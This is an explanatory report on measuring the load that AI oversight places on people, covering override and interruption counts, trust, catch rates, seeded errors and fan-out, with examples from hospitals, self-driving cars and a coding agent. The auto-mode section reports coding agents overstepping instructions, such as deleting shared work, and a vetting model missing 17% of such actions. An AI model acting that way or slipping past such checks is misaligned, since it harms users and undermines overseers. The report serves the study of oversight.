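# Measuring the load that AI systems place on the people who oversee them: overrides, trust and physiological strain

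## What human-side load is and what a measure of it is for

The human-side load of an AI system is the time, attention and effort a person must put in for the system's work to come out right, and the strain of doing so. A programmer who reviews code written by an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks largely by itself) bears some of this load, as do a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a head scan and a clerk who clicks "approve" all afternoon. The study of such work began before modern AI, in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, where automation had turned operators into supervisors. Software engineers now call much of this load the "oversight burden", which *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) defines as the effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what an AI system produces. Human-side load is a little wider, because it includes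 what that effort does to the person.

Accuracy scores don't measure any of this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate from the quality of the system. In an invented example, an AI agent at an insurance office decides whether to pay or refuse 1,000 claims a day and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers check the decisions before they go out. A manager who knows only that the agent is 90% accurate cannot tell how long the reviewers need, how many of the 100 errors they find, or how strained they are by the end of the day.

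### How people oversee a system

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a framework for effective human oversight that came out of a 2025 research seminar. They define oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it. An intervention is any act by which a person changes what the system does or delivers, such as approving, refusing, interrupting, editing or taking over. An override is an intervention that replaces the system's decision with the person's own.

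People can oversee an AI system before, during or after its work, and the load on them differs at each point. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of software agents, 12 of them from one company, about how they oversee the agents.

- **Beforehand**, developers set limits (one keeps a list of things the agent may never delete), write standing instructions, and work out a plan with the agent before letting it start. The cost is in the thinking. One developer compared composing a coherent prompt to writing a story.
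- **During the work**, a person can read the agent's log, pause it or stop it. These developers rarely did. One who had tried to steer a straying agent back on course found that it did not recover, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.
- **Afterwards** comes review, which they talked about most. One reads and approves every line. Review is slow because the code is somebody else's, and each fix sets it going again: the agent may have altered other places too, so the developer rereads the whole.
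- **Taking over** means doing the work oneself. A developer whose agent keeps missing the point writes the crucial piece of code by hand; a pilot switches off the autopilot and flies.

Many agents also pause and wait for permission to continue. People who repeatedly grant it stop looking closely at what they are approving, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue".

The person at the screen is rarely the only one overseeing an AI system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI-drafted report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer watches results across many patients and retrains the system when its performance drifts. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces the law and the contract. A claims office that timed only its reviewers would miss the hours spent on the other two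 layers.

According to the framework, people can monitor well only if they have the relevant information, notice it and read it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and a grasp of the situation, and the intervention must be feasible. Gaube and colleagues write that feasibility depends partly on how often people have to intervene and how much effort each intervention takes. Most attempts to measure load begin with these two quantities.

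### From the system's errors to the person's strain

Load builds up in stages. The system's errors, and how easy its interface makes them to find, create a demand on the person overseeing it. Demand is what the task and the system require, regardless of who the person is. The person responds with effort, and the process leaves them with some degree of strain.

The reviewer's load depends as much on the interface as on the error rate. A reviewer may be able to check the claims agent's decision at a glance if the screen shows the relevant policy clause beside it, but the same check takes minutes if the reviewer has to find the clause in another program. The agent is equally accurate in both cases. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of earlier research, describes how detailed explanations can overwhelm the people they were meant to help and push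 them towards accepting whatever the system proposes. When several agents work together, there are also intermediate outputs to verify, and one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input.

People may put less effort into overseeing an AI system than the task demands. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the system had been doing well. A demanding task can therefore feel easy to someone who checks too little and misses errors.

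Ergonomics has a standard vocabulary for the last link. ISO's *Ergonomic principles related to mental workload* (ISO 10075-1:2017, reviewed and confirmed in 2023) separates mental stress from mental strain. Mental stress is the "total of all assessable influences impinging upon a human being from external sources" that affect the person mentally. Mental strain is the immediate effect of that stress "within the individual depending on their current condition". The standard's examples of relevant conditions include skills, coping strategies, fatigue and mood. Engineers use the terms in a parallel way, with stress as the load on a material and strain as the resulting deformation. Stress in this sense is neutral, unlike the everyday word. It corresponds to demand, but also covers outside influences such as a noisy room.

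The standard gives "mental workload" itself no technical meaning and uses it as an umbrella term for both causes and effects. For measurement, it is more useful to define the term more narrowly, as the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Because capacity differs between people, the same file can take up all of one person's capacity but only half of another's.

Suppose two reviewers in the claims office receive the same batch of files in the same order. The first has handled claims for ten years, slept well, and spots an implausible repair estimate at sight. The second started last month, is at the end of a long shift, and keeps looking up rules, losing track and rereading. The work places the same demand on both, but the second reviewer is under more strain. A manager who judged the agent's quality by that reviewer's exhaustion would also be measuring inexperience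 and lack of sleep. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the figures measure results rather than strain, but they show how much the person can affect a result that seems to reflect only the system.

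Strain can be helpful or harmful, and it can come from monotonous work as well as from too much work. ISO lists learning among its consequences, along with a warming-up effect that makes a task easier soon after the start. Among the harmful effects, ISO distinguishes mental fatigue from monotony. Mental fatigue requires rest. Monotony, which develops slowly during long, uniform tasks and causes drowsiness and fluctuating performance, requires variety. A reviewer who clicks through hundreds of correct decisions may well be suffering from monotony, in which case shortening the queue would not address the problem.

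Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. Those whose work involved a high degree of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). A single survey cannot establish that the oversight caused the fatigue, because people with demanding jobs may be more likely to be given AI systems to supervise.

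### Trust and reliance

How much a person checks depends a good deal on trust. Most researchers start from the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is the behavior of following the system's output or leaving it to act.

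Some earlier authors had defined trust as the act of relying on a system. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because reliance also depends on other factors, including workload and self-confidence. An operator may trust an automated system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A claims reviewer with a full queue may accept decisions without trusting them. Trust is only one influence on reliance, so a count of accepted decisions does not measure trust.

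Trust affects load because, in Lee and See's phrase, it "supplants supervision" where direct observation is impractical. Distrust brings back the supervision and the work it involves. A reviewer who distrusts the claims agent opens the file behind every decision, and if they check all 1,000 perfectly, they will agree with the agent 900 times. A colleague who trusts the agent reads only the summary and clicks to approve. The colleague has less work, but whether that is good depends on calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches how good the system is.

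Lee and See describe failures that came from too much trust in automation and from too little. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A workload measure on the Royal Majesty's bridge would probably have shown low load. Load can be low because the system works well or because people have stopped monitoring it, and a workload measure alone cannot distinguish the two.

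Trust also changes with experience. One interviewee in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues examined an AI system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. The load on that person fell although the system had not changed, so load measured in the first week is a poor guide to load in the tenth.

### Three families of measure

Researchers can use behavioural, self-report and physiological measures. Behavioural measures cover overrides and other interventions, and the minutes people spend on them. Self-report measures are questionnaires about workload, effort and trust, and physiological measures are signals from the heart, eyes, skin and brain. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the field, sorts measures of trust into the same three groups. It adds that researchers have to infer trust because they cannot observe it directly. They face much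 the same difficulty with strain.

These kinds of evidence often disagree. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues collected all three, and in a third of its tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants missed the defect and rated their confidence in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent on a task was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing what they had found. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and mostly showed people settling down as the session went on. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings, averaging 4.14 for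 caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones.

### Four uses, and what each needs

**Comparing two systems.** A buyer choosing between two claims agents wants to know how much more one demands of its reviewers than the other. To keep differences in reviewers' skill and tiredness from affecting the comparison, the same people should review both agents on similar files and bring the final results to the same standard. The measure must also distinguish between systems with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems only 0.3 points apart in accuracy, where one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6% to reach the same reliability.

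A measure of load can help in **deciding how many systems one person can oversee**. This requires a unit that can be added across systems, such as minutes, rather than ratings on a five-point scale. The measure must also include what a trial with one system can't show, such as the added load of switching between systems and of two failing at once. The survey of US workers found a productivity ceiling at three AI tools, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers report highest rates of AI brain fry, report finds*. That is a useful hint, but "a tool" is a rough unit, since one may need a glance every hour and another constant attention.

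**Warning of overload.** A warning concerns one person on one day, so the relevant measure is strain, compared with that person's own baseline at rest or in an easy task. The reading has to arrive while a supervisor can still lighten the shift, and taking it must not add to the work, which rules out a questionnaire every ten minutes. It must also be repeatable, giving the same result when nothing relevant has changed, or staff will learn to ignore the alarm. It should also be valid, meaning that it tracks overload and not something unrelated, such as a coffee break. Neither property is safe to assume. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that competing measures of trust were multiplying while their repeatability and validity had yet to be determined.

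**Showing that oversight works.** This use matters legally because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duty applies to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. Evidence that reviewers are busy, tired or confident does not show that their oversight works. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn of an illusion of control in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

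They describe three ways for oversight to be effective, each more demanding than the last, and the claims office would need a different test for each. The test for handover is whether reviewers can decide claims themselves when the agent breaks down. The test for error detection is how many of the 100 wrong decisions they correct. For synergy, where people correct the errors and leave the right decisions alone, the office must also count the right decisions that reviewers overturn. If they correct 60 of the 100 wrong decisions but overturn 70 of the 900 right ones, the office sends out 110 wrong decisions a day, ten more than the agent would have made alone.

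## Counting overrides, approvals and interruptions

Counting interventions is the easiest way to start measuring load, because software that lets people approve, refuse or edit usually logs what they did. The count is one part of the override burden, which is the number of interventions a system needs together with the time and effort they take. Getting a useful number from the log requires deciding which acts count, how to treat acts that take very different amounts of effort, and what to divide the total by.

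### Defining the event

A reviewer in the claims office may reverse a refusal, correct a payment amount, fix a typing error in the letter to the customer, or write a payment condition into the file. All four actions change what the agent delivers, so all four are interventions. But fixing the typing error is not an override, because it leaves the agent's decision in place. An office that counts every edit will report a much higher figure than one that counts only reversals, even with the same agent and the same reviewers.

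Many hospital prescribing programs warn doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact badly, and a doctor who goes ahead anyway overrides the alert. According to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2000. For 33% of the overrides, the doctors' stated reason was that they would monitor the patient "as recommended", and for another 27% it was that they would adjust the dose as recommended. Counting these as accepted advice would lower the override rate to about 37%. Some doctors may have picked any reason that would close the window, so the true rate could lie anywhere between 37% and 92%.

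*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients, raises a similar difficulty. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%), most often because they wanted to repeat the blood pressure reading first. The study counted "remind me next visit" separately as a deferral, so the override rate includes some doctors who postponed the decision but leaves out others.

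The claims office could define an override as a reviewer changing the agent's decision to pay or refuse before the letter goes out, with several changes to one claim counted once. The office should log the reason separately so that it can regroup the overrides later without collecting them again.

### Sorting interventions by effort

In a single total of interventions, a click on "refuse" counts as much as an afternoon spent rewriting a rule. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, separates such cases with six levels of intervention ordered by mental effort. The levels apply both to systems that control something continuously, such as a car, and to systems that decide one case at a time, such as warehouse software that orders goods.

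| Level | What the person does | Example in continuous control | Example in case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses or rejects, then lets the system resume | Stops automatic parking until some children have passed | Delays one order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes over or corrects the current case | Drives past a construction site by hand | Enters the special requirements of an emergency |
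| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the current situation | Lowers the car's speed through a scenic landscape | Enters a rule that certain goods no longer get priority |
| 4 | Changes a setting to find out what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to see if the alarm was needed | Avoids a route to see if deliveries get faster at rush hour |
| 5 | Changes how the system will act later | Reduces garden watering for several days | Holds certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
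| 6 | Changes several linked processes and allows for side effects | Delays several household appliances until the sun is back | Holds an order for a court ruling although other deliveries depend on it |

The levels rank interventions by how much planning they need. At level 1, a person mostly has to decide when the system should resume. At level 5, the effects appear only later, so the person has to anticipate them. Herrmann derived the levels from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people plan and adjust what they do, and did not test them on users. The levels only give an order, so a level 6 intervention does not necessarily take six times as much effort as a level 1 intervention.

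The levels also leave out the work of finding the problem, since Herrmann places goal setting and orientation before the intervention begins. A claims reviewer may read a file for twenty minutes and then reject the decision with one click, which is a level 1 act. The taxonomy also excludes approvals, because it covers only acts that temporarily change the system's behaviour. An office that used it would need to add a category for approvals and time the reading separately.

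Sorting is still useful in practice. Herrmann argues that intervention should be an exception, and that frequent, similar interventions are a reason to reconfigure the system. In one example, a truck's brake assistant brakes needlessly when cars join the highway. If drivers suspend it at every entry ramp, it needs a different setting there. Similarly, if 50 of the 80 overrides in the claims office concern one misread policy clause, correcting how the agent handles that clause would remove most of the overrides.

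### Choosing the denominator

Analysts can divide interventions by cases, turns, sessions, hours or miles, and the choice can reverse a comparison between two systems. A turn is one stretch of an agent's work between starting and stopping. Suppose an old coding agent takes 20 turns to finish a job, and its user interrupts one of them. A new agent finishes the same job in 5 turns, and the user interrupts it once every two jobs. The interruption rate per turn has doubled, from 5% to 10%, but interruptions per job have halved.

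Rates per mile and per hour can differ just as sharply. A self-driving car that needs a human takeover every 600 miles will need one every 10 hours on a freeway at 60 miles an hour, but every 50 hours in city traffic at 12. A company that wants to know how often its safety drivers must act during a shift should count per hour. Finished claims are the better denominator for comparing two claims agents, since the office needs them from both. Publishing the raw totals along with the rate lets readers convert between denominators.

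### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Two counts of the same activity can seem to conflict, as with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, users approve the agent's actions one by one, but they can also let it run without asking, and they can interrupt it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage from late 2025 and early 2026. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

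The first pair of figures suggests that people oversee the agent less as they gain experience, but the second suggests that they oversee it more. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they oversee it. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they rarely need to interrupt. After they switch on auto-approval, they have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so much of their oversight is recorded as interruptions rather than as approval decisions.

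Other causes may contribute. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving every step. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. Anthropic takes the rising interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but the data do not include the mistakes users let pass, so they cannot establish how well anyone was monitoring.

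The reasons for interrupting also matter. Anthropic had Claude, its AI model, classify 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common reasons:

- The user supplied missing technical context or a correction (32%).
- Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).
- The user had received enough help to carry on alone (7%).
- The user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing the code (7%).
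- The user changed the requirements partway through (5%).

The last three reasons account for about a fifth of interruptions and don't imply that the agent did anything wrong, so a developer who counted every interruption as a failure would overstate the agent's faults.

The interruption count also omits the work of reading and answering the agent's requests. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for a password or some other form of access in 12%. If a new version of an agent asks more questions, users may be just as busy even if they interrupt it less.

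Rates per turn are hard to interpret because turns vary so much in length. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. For its own staff, Anthropic reported interventions per session, which fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This is some evidence that the staff had not merely stopped checking, since less checking would not be expected to improve results. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff may also have become better at giving instructions.

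### Approval fatigue

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue. But a careful user would also accept nearly everything from an agent that seldom asks to do anything harmful, so the rate alone doesn't prove fatigue. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how many of the accepted requests the user should have refused.

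Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second AI model vets the riskier actions in the user's place. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip this check. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions, for instance by deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement over no checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviews each action carefully. Anthropic gives no matching figure for tired users who approve actions by hand, which is the comparison a manager would most want.

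Auto mode also changes what the log contains. When the vetting model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed, and it prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A team that switches to auto mode will therefore log almost no approvals. The drop means that people click less, but it doesn't show whether the team catches more or fewer harmful actions than before.

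In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that get through review. Approval counts from milestone checks and step-by-step checks are not comparable, because one milestone approval might replace thirty step-by-step approvals and covers far more work than each of them.

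### Clinicians and computer alerts

Doctors have been overriding computer alerts for decades, and researchers have counted how often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87%. Rates were much lower in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, a study from Saudi Arabia that sampled 46,212 medication alerts. Doctors overrode 22% in the emergency room, 26% on the wards and 29% in outpatient clinics.

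Much of this variation comes from how hospitals design the alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into levels. Mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 0.99%. The overall rate was 33%. The hospital could have raised that rate by switching off the 52,146 reminders, without improving any prescriptions. The levels also covered different kinds of problem, so alert design alone does not explain the gap between them.

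Doctors may also override an alert because it appears at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that told doctors to verify a patient's home medications. It appeared if they opened the record before the pharmacists had done their part. Overriding it was sensible, so a high override rate pointed to a fault in the alert.

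The mix of patients can affect override rates even more than an alert's design. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrowly targeted alert, which appears when a doctor prescribes certain painkillers to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors in the study overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%, and in 2024 they overrode 40%. Emergency doctors overrode 4% and rheumatologists 57%. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had previously been prescribed a drug of this type, while the published counts imply a rate of about 4% for other patients. The rheumatologists' high rate may therefore reflect good reasons to continue drugs their patients have taken for years, rather than carelessness.

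Many overrides are justified. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one customised system were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also overlook alerts that could prevent harm.

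The choice of denominator also affects the clinical figures. At one academic medical center that the review describes, doctors and other staff received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, and a later check classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew and redesigned the system, cutting the number of alerts by 75%. If the number of admissions stayed the same, that left about 12 alerts per admission. If staff had kept overriding the same share of alerts, the override rate would not have reflected this drop in interruptions, but the number of overrides per admission would have.

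### Disengagements of self-driving cars

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report every disengagement. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition. A disengagement is the deactivation of the self-driving mode, either because of a detected failure in the technology or because safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. For cars without a driver, it is any case in which safety requires someone to deactivate the technology.

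Companies covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), about twice as many as the year before. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* drew these figures for three companies from the state's data:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
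|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between human interventions, so some stretches were almost certainly longer than 700 miles. The figures therefore do not support Consumer Watchdog's claim that the cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". They also do not show that Zoox's cars are three times as good as Waymo's. The California DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

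The number of disengagements a company records depends on its own choices. Testing new software on crowded downtown streets will produce more of them than sending finished software through quiet suburbs. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will also record more than one that tells them to wait, though it may well be safer. Companies differ in what they report too, which is why Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic".

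Under the rules, the reports excluded tests on private roads, outside California and in simulation. They also excluded all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer the public paid rides. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers. The statistic that people most often used to judge Waymo therefore largely excluded its best-tested service.

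Chance also adds some uncertainty. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, Zoox's 20 events are compatible with a true average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles between disengagements. As systems improve, disengagements become rarer, so the estimates become less precise unless the companies drive many more miles.

In April 2026 California adopted rules that drop disengagement reports. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV sided with commenters who wanted to avoid the "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". Companies must now report takeovers that follow a system failure, cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, and hard braking during tests. Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed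 limit of 35 miles an hour or more. This definition doesn't depend on a driver's judgement, so it is easier to compare across companies, but it no longer measures what people have to do. The reports on stuck cars come closer to measuring load because they include how many minutes the car stood still before a person drove it away. Companies no longer have to report precautionary takeovers with no system failure behind them, although these are part of a test driver's work.

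### Catch rate and needless override rate

An override rate cannot show whether the overrides were right, even with a good definition and a sensible denominator. Suppose two reviewers in the claims office check the same 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 80. The agent can only pay or refuse, so overriding a wrong decision corrects it and overriding a right one makes it wrong.

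| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Right decisions overturned | 10 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 20% |
| Needless override rate | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 40 | 140 |

Two reviewers with the same override rate can have opposite effects on the number of wrong decisions. Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 files wrong, and each reviewer overrides it on 80 files, a rate of 8%. The first corrects 70 errors and overrules 10 correct outputs, which reduces the number of wrong decisions to 40. The second corrects 20 errors and overrules 60 correct outputs, which raises the number to 140, so the office would do better without that reviewer. Overriding 80 files at random would have produced about 164 wrong decisions, which is not much worse. Two other measures distinguish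 the reviewers: the catch rate, which is the share of the system's errors that the person corrects, and the needless override rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that the person overrules.

The three rates are connected by a simple formula:

override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + (share of correct outputs × needless override rate)

For the first reviewer, this gives 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.011, or 8%. For the second, it gives 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.067, also 8%. Many other combinations give the same result. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking its work. Changes in the reviewers' trust can also change the rate while the agent's accuracy stays the same.

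An office that knows the agent's error rate can at least put bounds on how accurate its reviewers were. If the agent made 100 errors and the reviewers made only 80 overrides, they missed at least 20 errors and caught at most 80%. If they made 120 overrides, at least 20 were unnecessary. Even 100 overrides wouldn't show that they caught the errors, since they could have overridden the agent on 100 files it had handled correctly.

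To find the actual rates, the office needs an audit in which an experienced colleague decides a random sample of claims again, without seeing what the agent or the reviewer decided. The sample must include accepted decisions as well as overridden ones, because the missed errors are among the accepted ones. Of the 920 decisions the first reviewer accepted, 30 are wrong, against 80 for the second. A sample of 200 accepted decisions would turn up about 7 errors for the first reviewer and 17 for the second, enough to suggest a difference but not to measure it precisely. The audit should also record how serious each error was, since the catch rate counts a wrongly refused claim for a broken window the same as one for a house fire.

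### Seeded errors

Audits are slow, and good auditors are expensive. A quicker way to estimate the catch rate is to place known errors among the real cases and record how many the reviewers correct. The claims office could seed 20 wrong decisions into a week's files, but before the letters went out it would have to withdraw any that the reviewers missed. With only 20 errors, the estimate is rough. A reviewer who corrects 14 has a measured catch rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Adding more seeded errors narrows the range but gives the reviewers more work. Seeded errors measure only the catch rate, so the office still needs a sample of correct decisions to find the needless override rate.

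Dissanayake and colleagues seeded errors in a programming experiment, and their results show how little one can learn from a record of activity. Participants corrected the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), and they were almost as confident when they missed it as when they fixed it.

Most of them had made some effort to check. In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not expose the mistake. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with this kind of reasoning:

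- In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory automatic one.
- In 40 tasks they tested something that could go wrong with that particular task. In 23 others their checks were generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own work.
- In 35 tasks the test produced evidence of the defect, but in 5 of these the participant did not see what the evidence meant.
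- In 30 tasks participants recognised the defect from such evidence, and they fixed it in 26. They fixed two more by other routes.

Participants made extra checks in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, yet their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%, the largest change in the experiment. A count of checks would have missed this improvement, which came from choosing better things to check and reading the results more accurately. Counting keystrokes would have been no more informative. When participants fixed a defect, they had spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 42.5% when they missed it.

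The study also shows how seeding can distort what it measures. Between rounds, participants saw how their first solutions had done. One who had failed a task suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Reviewers who know or guess that someone is planting errors may be more careful than usual, which would make the measured catch rate higher than the everyday rate. Placement may also matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative, but a claims office would still be wise to place seeded errors at random.

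The choice of errors had an even larger effect. Catch rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so a test built from the easy defects would have made the same people look much better. Seeded errors overstate reviewers' performance if they are more obvious than the system's real mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a check on this for software security, which also works for human reviewers. It divides the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on independently seeded errors. If reviewers miss 30% of the claims agent's own errors but only 10% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 3, and the seeded test is far too optimistic. A ratio near 1 means that the seeded errors are a fair substitute for real ones.

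According to Ghanem, the ratio may be high for people partly because someone who reads the machine's verdict first no longer judges independently, and so tends to err on the same cases. Calculating the ratio requires an audit of real errors, but the office could do this every few months and rely on seeds in between. It could also build its seeds from mistakes that earlier audits found, with the agent's persuasive explanation still attached.

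## Measuring the time and attention a system takes

Timing the work captures how long each intervention takes and how long people spend watching a system that turns out to need nothing from them. A count of interventions leaves out both. Robotics researchers developed the basic measures in the early 2000s to find out how many robots one person could operate. The measures also suit AI agents, which, like those robots, work alone for a while and then need a person.

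### Neglect time, attention demand and fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines neglect time (NT) as how long a robot can go without its operator's attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. For example, one robot drives in the direction it is given until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. On average, its progress towards the target falls the longer it goes without attention. The acceptable level is a choice, and a stricter one gives a shorter neglect time. Harder surroundings also shorten it, so a neglect time measured in an open field is a poor guide to the neglect time in a dense wood.

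Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time the operator needs to get the robot working well again. Three measures follow from these two:

- attention demand = IE / (IE + NT), the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up
- free time = 1 − attention demand
- fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE, the number of robots one person can run at once

Suppose an AI agent that answers customers' complaints needs 2 minutes of instruction and then works acceptably for 8 minutes. Its attention demand is 2/10, or 0.2, which leaves four fifths of the person's time free and gives a fan-out of 5. A new version works alone for 16 minutes, but instructing it takes 6 minutes because the person has to spell out every exception beforehand. Although it works alone for twice as long, its attention demand rises to 6/22, or about 0.27, and its fan-out falls to 3.7.

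Olsen and Goodrich make the same point with a robot that accepts instructions only in formal logic. It might run for a long time unaided, but writing the instructions could take more time than the robot saves. They also count reprogramming as interaction, so if engineers spend a week adjusting a robot that then works alone for an afternoon, its attention demand on them is high.

Neglect time can also rise without any benefit. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer, but it reaches its target later. If an AI agent works at half the speed and needs the same instructions per task, one person can supervise about twice as many copies, but together they finish no more work than before. A buyer should therefore ask for the minutes of attention per finished task as well as the fan-out.

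### Testing the equation with simulated robots

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested these ideas with people who steered simulated robots through mazes to find targets. Simple robots stopped at any obstacle, "bounce" robots bounced off and kept trying, and "plan" robots detected nearby obstacles and planned a way round them. The operator controlled all three types by dragging a marker to where the robot should go.

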